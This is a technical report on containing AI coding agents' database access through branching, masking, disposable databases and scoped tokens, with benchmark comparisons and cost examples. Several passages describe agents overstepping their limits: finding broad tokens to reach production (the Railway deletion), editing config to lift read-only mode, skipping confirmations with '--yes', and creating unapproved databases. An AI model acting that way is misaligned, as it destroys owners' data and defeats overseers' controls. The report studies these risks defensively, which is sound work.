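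Data imports can cause similar surprises. *Database Branching*, by another database company, SingleStore, warns that any data pipelines in a branch start running as soon as a user attaches it, and advises users to check for pipelines they don't need and stop them.

Neon has extended branching beyond the database. Each branch has its own file storage and server functions, so a test can delete uploaded files without affecting those in production. But Neon can't branch a payment company's systems. Developers have to give the application a test key for payments, and branching doesn't ensure that they do.

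### Personal data and masking

A branch of a production database contains every name, address and phone number in the original. If ten agents each get a branch, all ten can access that personal data, often with less supervision than in production. Neon tells customers that directly branching a database that contains personal data "is not an option".

The usual remedy is masking, which replaces or hides sensitive values. Neon offers static masking in beta. The developer writes rules for particular columns, such as replacing each email address with a random one, and Neon rewrites the values when it creates the branch. The agent then works with realistic data that doesn't identify anyone, provided the rules cover all the identifying data. A rule for the phone column, for example, won't catch a number that a customer typed into a comment.

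Neon warns that resetting a masked branch restores the original data until somebody runs the anonymisation again. An agent that resets its branch before each attempt could therefore read real customer records, and it might not notice.

Static masking also reduces the benefit of copy-on-write because rewriting a column in every row produces new data that the branch can't share with production. A team could probably avoid most of this extra storage by masking one branch and creating the others from it.

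Aurora uses dynamic masking, which hides values from certain users when they read them but doesn't change the stored data. New branches inherit the masking rules from production. 李 cautions that inheriting security controls doesn't make the data anonymous, and that users keep their existing permissions. An agent that connects as a user allowed to see real values will also see them on the branch. 李 also suggests checking whether sensitive data remains in logs after the branch is deleted.

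Supabase protects production data mainly by leaving it out of branches. It tells customers who choose to include the data to treat the branch as carefully as production.

### Credentials that still reach the parent

A branch can copy the database's user accounts along with its data. If it copies their passwords too, an agent with the branch's login may need only the production database's address to log in there. Neon changed this in 2024 for branches created from a protected parent. These branches get new passwords, which remain in place after a reset, according to Neon's *Protected branches*. Databricks does the same on Lakebase, and Supabase gives every branch its own credentials.

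New database passwords don't affect secrets that an application stores in its own tables. If a shop keeps the key for its delivery company in a settings table, a branch with production data contains a working copy of that key.

Separate passwords also don't help if the agent can find the production login elsewhere. Developers often keep connection details for several databases in one file, and a coding agent that can read the project can usually read that file. The token that an agent uses to create branches may let it delete the parent. In the Railway incident, for example, the agent would still have had the token even if it had been working on a branch.

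## Tests of branching under agent workloads

Branching can contain agents' mistakes only if providers can supply branches as fast as agents need them. A developer might need one branch for a day's work, but an agent may try dozens of approaches to the same task, and some researchers want it to have a separate branch for each. Researchers at Columbia University tested six systems in March 2026 and found that none could do this for every kind of work they tried. One of the worst results came largely from faults that the provider has since fixed.

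### How agents query a database

Interest in large-scale branching comes partly from the Berkeley paper mentioned earlier, in which extra attempts raised the success rates of two small models by between 14% and 70%. Liu and colleagues tested the models on BIRD, a set of plain-language questions that a model answers by writing SQL. In one version, several agents tried each question independently and another agent picked one of their answers. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it settled on an answer.

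Much of this work was repetitive. A database runs a query as a series of smaller operations, such as reading a table or matching its rows with another table's, and a group of these operations is called a sub-plan. Across 50 attempts at each question, often less than 10% to 20% of the sub-plans were distinct. A database could in principle do the repeated work once and share the result.

A second study gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each needed data from two databases. The model tried every task twice and got about half of them right. It usually looked through the tables first and then tried pieces of the final query. When the researchers added hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average number of SQL queries fell by about 18%, from 12.7 to 10.4.

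These numbers may not describe current agents well. The two models in the first study, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, date from 2024, and o3 dates from 2025. A newer model would probably answer more of the BIRD questions on its first attempt, but people also give newer models harder tasks, which may take as many attempts. Both studies mainly tested how agents read data, whereas branches are most useful when agents change it. The paper's only data on agents making changes are Neon's figures for branches and rollbacks.

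### Probes, briefs and many versions at once

Liu and colleagues propose a design for a new kind of database for agents, but their paper doesn't describe a working system. An agent would send a "probe", which combines SQL queries with a "brief", a note in ordinary language about the agent's goal and how exact the answer must be. For a rough comparison of sales on the US West and East Coasts, the brief could allow any two states from each coast, and the database would pick the ones that require the least computation.

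The database could also return advice. If an agent searches for "CA" and finds nothing, the response might include a note that the table spells out state names. The database would store such findings for later agents, though the researchers warn that sharing them between users could compromise privacy.

For changes to data, the paper proposes "multi-world isolation". Each attempt would have its own version of the database, and the system would store the data they share only once. An agent might create thousands of nearly identical versions and discard all but one. The researchers consider existing copy-on-write systems, including Neon and Aurora, still far from supporting this.

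An isolated version protects the original even if the agent has misunderstood its task, whereas containment through a brief would depend on the agent describing its intentions correctly and on another AI model, inside the database, interpreting them.

In its response, *Agents Need Branches* (2025), DoltHub agreed with the paper's claims about branches and regretted that the researchers hadn't heard of its product, Dolt.

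### What BranchBench does

The Columbia researchers built BranchBench to test how existing databases handle this kind of work. It uses scripted workers instead of agents, so the results don't depend on any AI model. The test database imitates a wholesale business, with warehouses, customers, orders and stock.

Each step of the benchmark has four phases. A worker creates a branch from an existing one and connects to it, changes the data or the table structure, runs queries to evaluate the result, and then, with a fixed probability, deletes the branch. Ang and colleagues vary the number of workers, the amount of work in each step and the shape of the branch tree to imitate five kinds of task.

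| Workload | What the workers do | Workers × steps | Branches pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Add a column, fill it in and test it | 5 × 20 | 10% |
| Failure reproduction | Replay old changes to find the one that caused an error | 1 × 10 | All |
| Data cleaning | Try different repairs and compare them | 10 × 20 | None |
| Tree search | Extend the most promising plans one change at a time | 10 × 100 | 10% |
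| Simulation | Play out 1,000 random futures at once | 1,000 × 1 | All |

To reproduce a failure and find which of 1,000 logged changes caused it, an agent needs only about ten branches. It replays the first 500 changes on one branch and checks for the error. If the error appears, it discards the branch and replays only the first 250 on a new one.

Tree search is much more demanding. In the paper's example, an agent decides which warehouse should ship each order. It makes a branch for each choice it tries, estimates the total shipping cost, and returns to whichever partial plan looks best. It has to keep many branches because any of them might be worth extending. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%.

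The researchers tested four products, Neon, Dolt, Xata and Tiger Data, and two methods built into ordinary Postgres. The first method copies a database using the file system's copy-on-write feature, and the second uses transactions and savepoints. Each system had two hours per workload.

| System | Software development | Failure reproduction | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
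| Neon | 25 of 100 steps | Completed | 26 of 200 | 33 of 1,000 | 348 of 1,000 |
| Dolt | Completed | Completed | Completed | 170 of 1,000 | Timed out |
| Tiger Data | Partial | Completed | 16 of 200 | Partial | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Postgres file copies | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |
| Postgres transactions | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |

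No system completed all five. Most of the detailed results are for Neon and Dolt, which the researchers also compared on a smaller version of the benchmark that both could finish.

### Neon and the limit of 20

Creating a branch was up to 25 times slower in Neon than in Dolt, and switching to one was up to 1,500 times slower. Neon sends each request for a new branch over the network to its control plane, which registers the branch and starts a machine to run Postgres for it. Dolt only records a new name for a point in its history, and it switches branches by reading from a different point.

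Neon gives each branch its own processor and memory, which makes the branches faster to use. As a result, when the researchers added branches and queried them all at once, Neon's total read capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of branches.

Neon did badly in the tree search because it would not start more machines. According to Neon's *Connection errors*, a customer can have 20 machines active at once by default, not counting the one for the main branch. In software development and the tree search, workers keep nine out of ten branches, so they would reach this limit after about 22 steps. Neon managed 25 steps in software development and 33 in the tree search. It got further in the simulation, where workers delete each branch immediately and free its place.

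The limit applies only to running machines. A project can store many more branches, up to 1,000 on Neon's plan for platforms that create databases for their users. By default, Neon suspends a machine after five minutes without a query, and customers can suspend one themselves or ask for a higher limit. When Neon refused a branch, BranchBench recorded a failed step and moved on. An agent that suspended the branches it wasn't using would probably have completed more of the search, with a short wait whenever it returned to one.

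In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Ang and colleagues report reaching the limit even on Neon's most expensive subscription. Neon describes the limit as protection against unintended usage, and it does stop a runaway agent from starting hundreds of machines at the customer's expense.

Neon also used more storage in the software development workload, 4 GB compared with Dolt's 93 MB, although it completed only a quarter of the steps. Filling in a new column rewrites the rows, so the branches share less data. The researchers treat Neon's figure as a rough estimate because its storage statistics start late and update only once an hour. In the data cleaning workload, Dolt used about 20 times as much storage as Neon. Each step added a column with the same default value in every row, and Dolt writes that value out for each row while Postgres records it only once.

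### Why Dolt's reads were slow

Doltgres, a version of Dolt that accepts Postgres commands, completed three workloads, more than any other system. But some of its reads took up to 4,000 times as long as Neon's. The researchers attributed the slow reads mainly to Dolt's tree-shaped storage, which grows with every branch and change.

Another of their tests casts doubt on this explanation. When they increased the number of branches but used only one, reads on that branch didn't slow down. When they used all the branches at once, Dolt's total capacity stopped growing at four branches, because the branches share one server's processor and disk. Competition for the server may therefore explain part of the problem, but it can't explain why a single query was thousands of times slower when little else was running.

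In its early June response, DoltHub (2026) welcomed the benchmark and accepted that its storage design reduces performance somewhat, but wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a 4,000-fold difference. Most of the slower queries took two to five times as long as on Neon, which is much closer to DoltHub's own measurements.

Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) identified two faults in how Doltgres planned queries. The first affected searches for a range of orders. Postgres used an index to find the right rows, but Doltgres failed to match the query to its index, so it read all 150,000 rows in the table. A typical search took 1,032 milliseconds in Doltgres, compared with 1.5 in Postgres. A fix reduced the Doltgres time to 1.58 milliseconds.

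The second fault affected the query that evaluates each simulated future. The query has to match order lines with stock records, and Doltgres looked up the stock separately for every order line, which took about 44 seconds. Postgres reads through both tables once and matches the rows in memory, which took about 0.2 seconds. Several fixes reduced Doltgres's time to 4 seconds, still about 18 times slower than Postgres, partly because only Postgres divides the work among several processes.

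Immature software therefore caused much of the slowness, which was not an unavoidable result of making branches lightweight. But DoltHub's tests don't explain all of it, because even before the fixes the simulation query took only about 206 times as long as in Postgres, well short of 4,000. Many branches competing for one server might explain the rest, although Neon and ordinary Postgres may also differ on this query. DoltHub published new times for the two queries but not for the complete workloads, so it isn't clear how much further Doltgres would now get with the tree search.

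DoltHub (2026) reported in August that Doltgres 1.0 takes on average 2.6 times as long as Postgres across a standard set of database tests, down from 4.4 times. That is a tolerable delay for most trial work.

### Xata, Tiger Data and ordinary Postgres

Xata's five failures are weak evidence about its technology. The researchers left Xata out of most experiments because its branches took too long to create, and Xata's team disabled the researchers' access to its API during the tests. The researchers don't explain why access was disabled. They believe Xata should have been able to complete at least the failure reproduction.

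Xata has since cut the time it takes to create a branch from more than 20 seconds to one or two, according to *A thousand Postgres branches for $1* (Golubenco, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Creating 1,000 branches one after another would have taken over five and a half hours at the old speed and would now take roughly 17 to 33 minutes.

Tiger Data was also slow to create branches, and it limited how often the researchers could send requests. They found no documentation of these limits. The branches were fast once created, because each runs as a separate service.

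The two Postgres methods completed the simulation, but none of the four products did. Every simulated future starts from the same original and disappears as soon as a worker has evaluated it, so the simulation doesn't need lasting branches. Most of the other workloads keep several results, which transactions can't do. The file-copy method can't copy a busy production database because everyone must disconnect from the original while Postgres copies it.

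### How realistic the tests are

In a May 2026 update on the blog of DAPLab, their group at Columbia, the benchmark's creators acknowledged that production workloads don't yet put this much strain on databases. They said they aimed to find weaknesses before real agents do. Lakebase projects average about ten branches, far fewer than in a tree search that keeps hundreds live at once.

The comparison between Neon and Dolt wasn't controlled either. The researchers couldn't run Neon's open-source version reliably, so they used the hosted service and ran Dolt on a server they rented. Neon's times therefore include network and control-plane delays. Those delays exaggerate the difference in branching speed but not the slowness of Dolt's reads, since Dolt had the advantage of running locally.

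DoltHub objects to two parts of BranchBench's workload design. The benchmark compares branches by opening a separate connection to each and combining the answers outside the database, whereas Dolt can query several branches with one SQL command. Its scripted workers also create new branches from any existing branch that has room for another. DoltHub expects a real agent to keep its own branch and create helper agents that work on branches of it. Neither objection applies to the results for creating a branch or reading from it.

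The benchmark is easier than real use in one important way, because all the branches belong to a single task and nobody else is using the database. None of the four phases merges a branch into production, and no worker tries to damage anything outside its branch. BranchBench therefore tests whether providers can supply enough branches quickly, but not how well those branches protect the original database.

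### A thousand branches on MatrixOne

A later test suggests that a database can support many simultaneous branches. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added branching, comparison and merging to MatrixOne, a database designed for cloud storage. Most of them work for MatrixOrigin, the company that makes MatrixOne. Copying a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds because MatrixOne copied only the list of the table's files.

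They then ran BranchBench's workloads on about 47 million rows. MatrixOne completed the simulation with 1,000 simultaneous agents in 400 seconds, while the MySQL-compatible version of Dolt didn't finish within two hours. With ten times as much data, MatrixOne took 600 seconds. It was 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt on the other four workloads.

The other four results are less impressive than they look because each test used only five agents, with 20 steps per agent. The tree search therefore had 100 steps instead of 1,000, so MatrixOne hasn't passed the longer test that Neon and Dolt failed. The company behind MatrixOne also ran these tests itself, on hardware it chose.

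Gou and colleagues found that creating branches was no longer the main constraint. With 1,000 agents working at once, running the agents' queries on shared machines took most of the time. The researchers suggest giving each branch a quota of computing power, perhaps based on its agent's progress, but they haven't built this.

### Which work can have a branch for every attempt

Protecting production takes far fewer branches than BranchBench uses. An agent that makes 50 attempts on a single branch can at worst ruin that branch, and production is as safe as if each attempt had its own. The extra branches protect the agent's earlier work and let it compare alternatives. The poor results for the larger workloads therefore mostly affect agents that search among many alternatives, and only indirectly affect the protection of production.

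With the providers tested, it is already practical to use one branch per task for ordinary software work, and in many cases one per attempt. An agent that tries one change at a time can delete each failed branch or reset it to match its parent. Branching is also practical for finding the cause of a failure, since Neon, Dolt and Tiger Data all completed that workload.

The choice of provider matters more for work that keeps dozens of branches running at once, such as several agents building features or comparing ways to clean up data. Dolt handled this even before the fixes. On Neon, the customer would need to suspend idle branches or obtain a higher limit. In March, the hosted Postgres products still could not run a long tree search with hundreds of live branches, and MatrixOne's result covers only a much shorter search.

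Speed can still affect safety indirectly. If a new branch takes 20 seconds or the provider refuses to create one, a developer may let the agent work on shared staging or even production instead. Xata's improvement may therefore help contain agents, even though its branches are no better isolated than before.

Branches that share a machine can also affect one another's performance. On Dolt, an agent running a huge query on its own branch could slow down production if both are on the same server, although it couldn't change production data. Neon largely avoids this by running branches on separate machines, and Dolt users could get similar protection by giving agents a copy of the database on another server.

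An agent's attempts usually involve more than a database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls database branching "necessary but not sufficient" because agents also change files and keep information in running programs. For example, if an agent returns to an earlier database branch but leaves its Python program running, the program may still have columns in memory that no longer exist in the database. The Columbia group behind the paper is developing Checkpoint-lite, a tool to save and restore these parts together. In early tests, it saved an agent's files in 66 milliseconds and took 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB of files and memory, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. A 1.46-second save may be quick enough for an agent that works for minutes between attempts, but 1,000 of them in a row would add about 24 minutes to a search.

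## Disposable databases and sign-up without a person

A branch copies an existing database, but agents often start from nothing. An agent that builds a prototype or keeps notes on a long task can use a new, empty database and abandon it afterwards. Mistakes there can't affect production, and customer data is at risk only if somebody puts it in. Such disposable databases used to cost too much to hand out freely, but they are now cheap enough that Neon gives them to agents without an account. As a result, a company's agents can acquire databases that nobody at the company knows about.

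### Paying only while a database is in use

Many hosted databases run on a machine that the customer pays for all the time. Neon points out that Amazon RDS, a hosting service, charges for a Postgres machine while it runs, however little work it does. *Lakebase* (Dange, Dragus and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to designs that tie storage and computing together, which make customers rent enough capacity for their busiest moments.

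Neon avoids much of this cost by suspending a machine after five idle minutes. No data is lost, because it is stored elsewhere. While the machine is suspended, the customer pays for storage but not for computing. The next query starts a machine again, typically within a few hundred milliseconds. Providers call this scale-to-zero. Supabase pauses free projects after a week of low activity but doesn't automatically pause paid ones.

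### What 1,000 short-lived databases cost

Suppose a company's agents create 1,000 databases, use each for ten minutes and leave 20 MB of data in each for a month. Neon's Launch plan allows 100 projects, so the company needs the Scale plan, which allows 1,000. Scale charges $0.222 an hour per compute unit, and the smallest machine is a quarter of a unit.

If every machine ran all month (730 hours), the company would pay for 0.25 × 730 × 1,000 = 182,500 unit-hours, or about $40,500. With scale-to-zero, each machine runs for 0.25 hours (ten minutes of work and five idle minutes), so the company would pay for 0.25 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 62.5 unit-hours, or about $14. Storage adds $7 in both cases.

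Two other providers charge less for this example. The database company SurrealDB has a $15-a-month plan with 1,000 database hours and 25 GB of storage, of which the agents would use about 170 hours and 20 GB. Turso allows unlimited databases on all its paid plans, which start at $4.99 a month.

| Plan | Approximate cost for the month |
|---|---|
| Neon Scale, machines always on | $40,500 |
| Neon Scale, machines stop when idle | $21 |
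| SurrealDB Earth Pro | $15 |
| Turso Developer, if usage stays within the plan's limits | $5 |

The example is extreme. A company that deleted each always-on database after ten minutes would pay Neon only about $9 for computing, slightly less than with scale-to-zero. So scale-to-zero saves money mostly because no person or agent has to remember to delete the databases. It saves nothing on a database in constant use, since the machine never stops.

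### How Turso fits millions of databases on a server

Scale-to-zero on Neon still involves starting a machine for each database. Turso avoids this by storing each database as a SQLite file and opening it only when a request arrives. Turso designed each server to hold millions of databases, assuming that most are inactive at any moment.

Because a file on one server's disk could be lost if the disk failed, Turso saves each change to S3 Express, a fast version of Amazon's online storage, before confirming the change to the customer. In Turso's tests, a small write to S3 Express took about 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 31 milliseconds on ordinary S3. Writing safely to a local disk takes about 2 milliseconds, so the extra delay is small for most applications.

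The number of uploads is a harder problem. Turso's cheapest paid plan lets a customer write 25 million rows a month, and Amazon charges $0.0025 for every 1,000 uploads. If each row needed its own upload, Turso would pay $62.50 to serve a customer who pays $4.99. Turso's servers instead wait a few milliseconds and send changes from many databases in one upload. When 100 busy databases split the cost, each one's share falls to around 60 cents. Putting many customers on one server therefore saves money on storage charges as well as machines.

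The server reads from a copy of the database on its own disk. Turso splits each file into 128 KB segments, so a database that moves to another server can answer queries before the whole file arrives. Every few minutes, the server merges recent changes into the file and stores the result on ordinary S3. Turso keeps the old versions, and customers can restore a database to any point up to 90 days back.

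Turso writes that its databases have no cold starts because there is no process to start. That seems slightly optimistic, since a server without the database file on its disk must first fetch at least part of it. In the company's own tests, reading 128 KB from ordinary S3 took 24 milliseconds on average, which is still much faster than starting a machine.

S3 Express also keeps data in only one of Amazon's data-centre zones, and Amazon promises 99.95% uptime. That allows about 22 minutes of downtime a month, which could affect every database in the zone at once.

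### Why Supabase bought Turso

Supabase normally gives each project its own Postgres database and machine, which is more than an agent needs to store a list. It hired a developer to work on a smaller version for agents, "Supabase Lite". Supabase wrote at the time that it hadn't decided what form this would take, but its ideas included smaller, cheaper and simpler databases.

In October 2026 it bought a company that already had them. Copplestone predicts that agents will soon want more databases than the world can run, and presents Turso's shared servers as a solution. Glauber Costa, a co-founder of Turso, will lead the combined work on infrastructure for agents.

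Firerun's *Supabase Buys Turso to Give AI Agents Their Own Databases* (2026) identifies the planned move from SQLite to Postgres as the main test of the purchase, because the two engines differ in data types, versions of SQL and how they handle simultaneous changes. For example, SQLite will by default store the word "unknown" in a column meant for numbers, while Postgres rejects it. An agent could therefore build a prototype that works on SQLite but fails when it moves to Postgres. The developer would presumably also have to replace any limits set through Turso's tokens with Postgres permissions, and a mistake could give an agent more access than before.

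Firerun quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News whose team left Turso after long periods of slow responses in some regions, with no notice on Turso's status page. This is one anonymous complaint, but a customer with thousands of databases on shared servers depends heavily on how well the provider runs them.

### One database per agent

Cheap databases make it affordable to separate agents completely. In a shared database, every query must filter for the right customer's or agent's rows. Hitchcock (2026), in *One isolated database per agent or customer*, warns that a single missing filter can expose someone else's data. If each agent or customer has its own database, a query can reach only the database it is connected to, and a leaked password opens only that one. The company can also delete a customer's data simply by deleting the whole database.

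Hitchcock's company, SurrealDB, launched a service for this called Earth on 3 November 2026. Creating an instance takes about half a second, and restarting an idle one takes about 0.3 seconds. Each instance has its own storage and signs its tokens with its own key, so a token issued for one instance doesn't work on another. The infrastructure enforces this separation even if the agent writes a careless query.

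The social network Bluesky already gives each account on its data servers a separate SQLite database. Poke, an assistant that builds websites for people who text it, uses Turso in a similar way. According to Turso's *How Poke Gives Every User Their Own Database, Without Them Ever Knowing*, every site has its own database, so a security hole in one site doesn't expose the others' data. Many of these sites are games that someone shares with friends for a week and then forgets, and Poke doesn't have to pay for an idle machine for each one.

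Agents that work together need to see the same data, so giving each agent its own database doesn't always suit them. CTO.new, which runs businesses staffed by AI agents, gives each business one database that all its agents share. Turso's *CTO.new Coordinates Tens of Thousands of AI Agents* explains that CTO.new considered keeping the database inside the agents' sandbox, the isolated machine where they run code. But the sandbox would then have to be running, at a cost of cents per minute, whenever anyone wanted to check what an agent planned to do next.

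Separate databases limit how far a mistake spreads, but an agent can still delete everything in its own database, which may be the only copy of a customer's work. Separation also doesn't help if an agent finds a control-plane token that allows deletion, since it could then delete all 1,000 databases.

### Databases that delete themselves

Scale-to-zero stops compute charges, but an abandoned database keeps its data, and anyone who finds the password can still open it. Neon charges $1.50 a month for each branch above a plan's allowance, even if the branch is idle, so 1,000 forgotten branches could cost nearly $1,500 a month. It advises customers to delete unused branches or give them an expiry time.

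Prisma, which makes database tools for developers, has a command that creates a temporary Postgres database without an account, as described in *Your AI Agent Needs a Database. Give It One in Five Seconds*. Prisma deletes the database after 24 hours unless a person claims it. It also removes preview environments, which are temporary versions of an app for testing, after 48 hours without use unless a developer pins them (Prisma, 2026).

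A fixed lifetime guarantees that the provider will delete a database, but somebody may still need it. An idle limit avoids this, but a forgotten program that sends one query an hour could keep the database from ever expiring. If an employee starts storing real orders in an agent's test database without knowing about the deadline, the provider will delete those orders even though the agent made no mistake.

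### How an agent gets a Neon database without an account

An agent that needs a database may get stuck at a sign-up form, an email confirmation or a request for an API key while its user is away. In September 2026 Neon launched a way round this called Claimable Neon. Landgraf and Proser (2026), in *Claimable Neon*, describe it as a separation of creating a database from owning it. Neon documents the process, which works like this:

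1. The agent reads `auth.md`, a public file that explains how agents can register.
2. It runs `neon claim create --env-pull`. Neon registers an anonymous agent, without asking for a name, an email address or a payment card, and creates a project.
3. Neon returns an identity assertion, a signed secret that represents this registration. The command-line program saves it in a secure store, and later commands exchange it for access tokens that last 15 minutes each.
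4. The program writes the database's address, user name and password to `.env`, a text file in the agent's working folder. Any ordinary Postgres program can now connect.
5. When the agent wants to hand the project over, it runs `neon claim accept --no-open`, which prints a link for a person to open. The link's code lasts 15 minutes, and the agent can request a new one.
6. The person signs in to Neon and chooses which organisation will own the project.

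Until a person claims the project, it can store up to 100 MB and transfer up to 1 GB, and it expires after 72 hours if unclaimed. The agent can run SQL, create branches and add user logins, but it can't use Neon's file storage, server functions or access to AI models. If the agent requests one of these, Neon refuses and tells it to ask a person to claim the project. These limits apply to each project, so an agent that registered ten times might get ten projects, unless Neon blocks repeated registrations.

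The password in `.env` belongs to the database's owner account, so any program that can read the file, including an agent, can change or delete everything in the database. When a person starts the claim, Neon cancels the password and the access tokens, then transfers the project, and finally cancels the identity assertion. The agent then has no access unless the new owner grants it. An app that still uses the old password will stop working, and the owner will probably fix that by putting the new password in the same file.

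Landgraf and Proser write that Neon considered admitting only agents from a list of known companies, which would have been more predictable. It chose anonymous registration partly to see which agents would turn up and what they would ask for. The standard behind `auth.md`, which the login company WorkOS announced in May 2026 (WorkOS, *MCP Night 4 recap*, 2026), also allows two stricter methods. An agent's maker can vouch for a signed-in user, or the agent can wait while a person signs in and confirms a code. Both methods link the database to a person from the start, but with the second, the agent would be stuck again if its user was away.

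Not every provider accepts these registrations yet. Cloudflare's *auth.md* tells agents not to try to register while the company works on support.

### Databases that nobody approved

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent for a tool to track job applicants. The agent finds no database account, so it creates an anonymous project and fills it with names, addresses and interview notes. If the recruiter doesn't claim the project within three days, the data disappears. If the recruiter claims it with a personal account, the company's applicant records are in a database that its security team can't see, back up or delete.

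Neon's limits keep down the cost of anonymous projects but would do little to prevent this, because personal data takes up very little space. At 500 bytes per person, 100 MB can hold records on 200,000 people.

Shadow IT is technology that employees use without approval. In the December interview that Knight reported, Supabase's Kris Talajic cited IBM research showing that the share of cyberattacks coming through shadow IT had doubled in a year to more than 40%. That figure covers all shadow IT, so it is weak evidence about databases that agents create. Talajic and Supabase's Harold Giménez also have a commercial interest in the subject, and Knight's article quotes no security chief directly.

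Giménez recommends that companies standardise on one platform instead of restricting what employees can build. Otherwise, Giménez said, agents will build on different providers' systems. This advice is convenient for Supabase, but it is reasonable, because a security team can set rules, review access and delete old projects much more easily in one company account than across a dozen providers. A ban might also lead employees to use agents on their own computers, where the company has even less control.

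But standardising works only if agents use the approved account. Neon tells agents to create an anonymous project only after checking that no account exists, but an agent could skip the check or fail to find the company's account. A company can set a firmer limit by blocking its agents' machines from connecting to unapproved providers. The block works whatever the agent decides, but it doesn't cover an employee's own laptop at home.

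## Scoped credentials and access controls for agents

A branch or a disposable database protects production only if the agent has no credential that reaches production. During 2026, Supabase and Neon made it much easier to issue a credential limited to one project or one kind of work. But older, broader credentials still work, and an agent that finds one can use it to bypass the limits on its assigned credential.

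### How a provider authorises a request

A program that calls a provider's API sends its token in a line that begins with "Authorization: Bearer". "Bearer" means that the provider accepts the token from whoever presents it. The provider checks that the token is still valid, finds the account behind it, and carries out the requested operation if the token allows it.

This process doesn't tie the token to a task. A developer who saves a token in a file for a nightly backup script gives the same access to every other program that can read the file, and a coding agent can usually read many files. The token in the Railway incident covered the user's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that, although a narrower token was available, Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

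Neon's *Manage API Keys* includes a one-line command that creates a key and adds it to a `.env` file. By default, the key gives access to everything its owner can access, in every organisation, until someone revokes it. Neon's command-line program prints a warning about this, but an agent that later opens the file won't see the warning.

### Browser consent and short-lived tokens

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password or a permanent token. With Railway's MCP server, it works like this:

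1. The developer adds the server's address to the program that runs the agent.
2. The program opens a browser window, and the developer signs in to Railway.
3. On a consent page, the developer picks the workspaces (team accounts) and projects that the program may use.
4. Railway issues an access token for those projects.
5. The program sends the token with every tool call until it expires.

Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour. A program that needs longer access can request a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without involving the user. A stolen access token therefore works for an hour at most, but a stolen refresh token could work for much longer.

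Expiry mainly protects against forgotten and stolen tokens. It does little to prevent mistakes, because an agent with a valid token can delete a database in a second. The choice of projects in step 3 helps more, because an agent limited to a staging project can't delete a production database.

The consent page helps only if people read it. Neon shows where the sign-in will return, for example "Returns to claude.ai", and tells users to approve only if this matches the program they are connecting. A user who approves without checking might authorise somebody else's program.

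Consent can also be broad. A developer who connects Supabase's MCP server chooses in the browser which organisation to share. Supabase warns on its setup page that the agent can then reach every project in that organisation unless the developer also selects a project in the server's settings.

### Settings on Supabase's MCP server

Customers restrict Supabase's server by adding settings to its URL. `project_ref` limits the agent to one project and removes the tools for listing, creating and pausing projects. `read_only` turns on the read-only mode described earlier. `features` selects groups of tools, so a customer can, for example, offer only database queries and documentation. Most groups are on by default.

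The groups overlap in at least one place. A Supabase notebook is a saved set of queries that anyone with access to the project can write. Supabase notes that an agent can run those queries if the notebooks group is on, even when the database group is off.

The server can also pause when it detects SQL that would destroy data and ask the user to confirm. Supabase describes this as a guardrail, because the detection may miss some commands and some client programs answer the question automatically. If the client can't display the question, the SQL runs. For notebooks, the server instead refuses to run a query that needs confirmation if it can't ask. This is safer, but applying it to ordinary SQL would break more existing setups.

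These settings often sit in a configuration file in the developer's project folder. An agent with permission to edit files there could remove `read_only` from the address, which would probably lift the restriction the next time the program connected. Editing the file would not remove limits attached to the credential, such as the read-only access that Neon lets users choose on its consent page.

Supabase's advice on production has become less strict. In May 2026, Supabase told customers never to connect its MCP server to production data. By November, it accepted such a connection for tasks that need evidence from production, if the customer selects one project, turns on read-only mode and limits the tools. Between those dates, Supabase released prepared prompts for agents that monitor live projects. This may explain the change, since an agent can't monitor production without access to it.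 Neon still recommends its MCP server for development and testing only.

### Scoped tokens on Supabase

Until August 2026, every personal access token on Supabase gave the same access as its owner's account. Supabase began testing scoped tokens with a small group of users on 10 August (Supabase, 2026), but the MCP server didn't accept them yet. Customers who needed a token for an agent, for example on an automated build machine with no browser, still had to create one with full access.

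Supabase made scoped tokens available to everyone on 6 October. The MCP server now checks the token's permissions on each tool call, according to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026).

To create a scoped token in Supabase, a developer chooses the projects it covers, grants read or read-write access to each kind of resource, and sets an expiry date up to a year away. A review page then shows the resulting access and a risk level. Nobody can edit the permissions afterwards, so a developer who forgot one has to create another token. Supabase also checks the owner's current role on every request, so the token loses access to a project if its owner does.

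Some permissions cover more than their names suggest. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, write access to "Project settings" allows a program to pause, restart or delete a project. The tool that applies migrations needs only write access to "Migrations", which is separate from write access to "Database". A migration can drop a table, so an agent with write access to migrations but read-only access to the database could presumably still destroy data.

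Developers can also bypass scoped tokens unintentionally. The usual browser login for Supabase's command-line program creates a full-access token, and commands that connect with the database password aren't subject to a scoped token's limits.

Supabase has reduced the second risk a little with a preview feature, available since May, that lets administrators allow users to connect to the database with a personal token instead of the password. The administrator chooses each user's database role and how long the access lasts, up to 90 days. Removing a user from the project ends their access immediately, whereas a shared password would keep working until somebody changed it.

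Version 3 of the command-line program, released in November, helps prevent accidental changes to production databases. According to Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, some commands in version 2 could reach a production database when the user gave no target. In version 3, database commands use a local copy unless the user adds `--remote`, and the program asks for confirmation before it changes a hosted project, with "no" as the default answer. An agent that has decided to change production can still skip the question by adding `--yes`.

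### A token for development branches only

The agent in the earlier example adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records. Its developer wants it to experiment freely without touching production, so they give it a Supabase token with write access to development branches and no access to production ones.

The agent can create a branch, reset it after a failed attempt and delete it at the end. But if it calls `merge_branch` to add the new column to production, Supabase rejects the call, because merging now requires write access to production branches.

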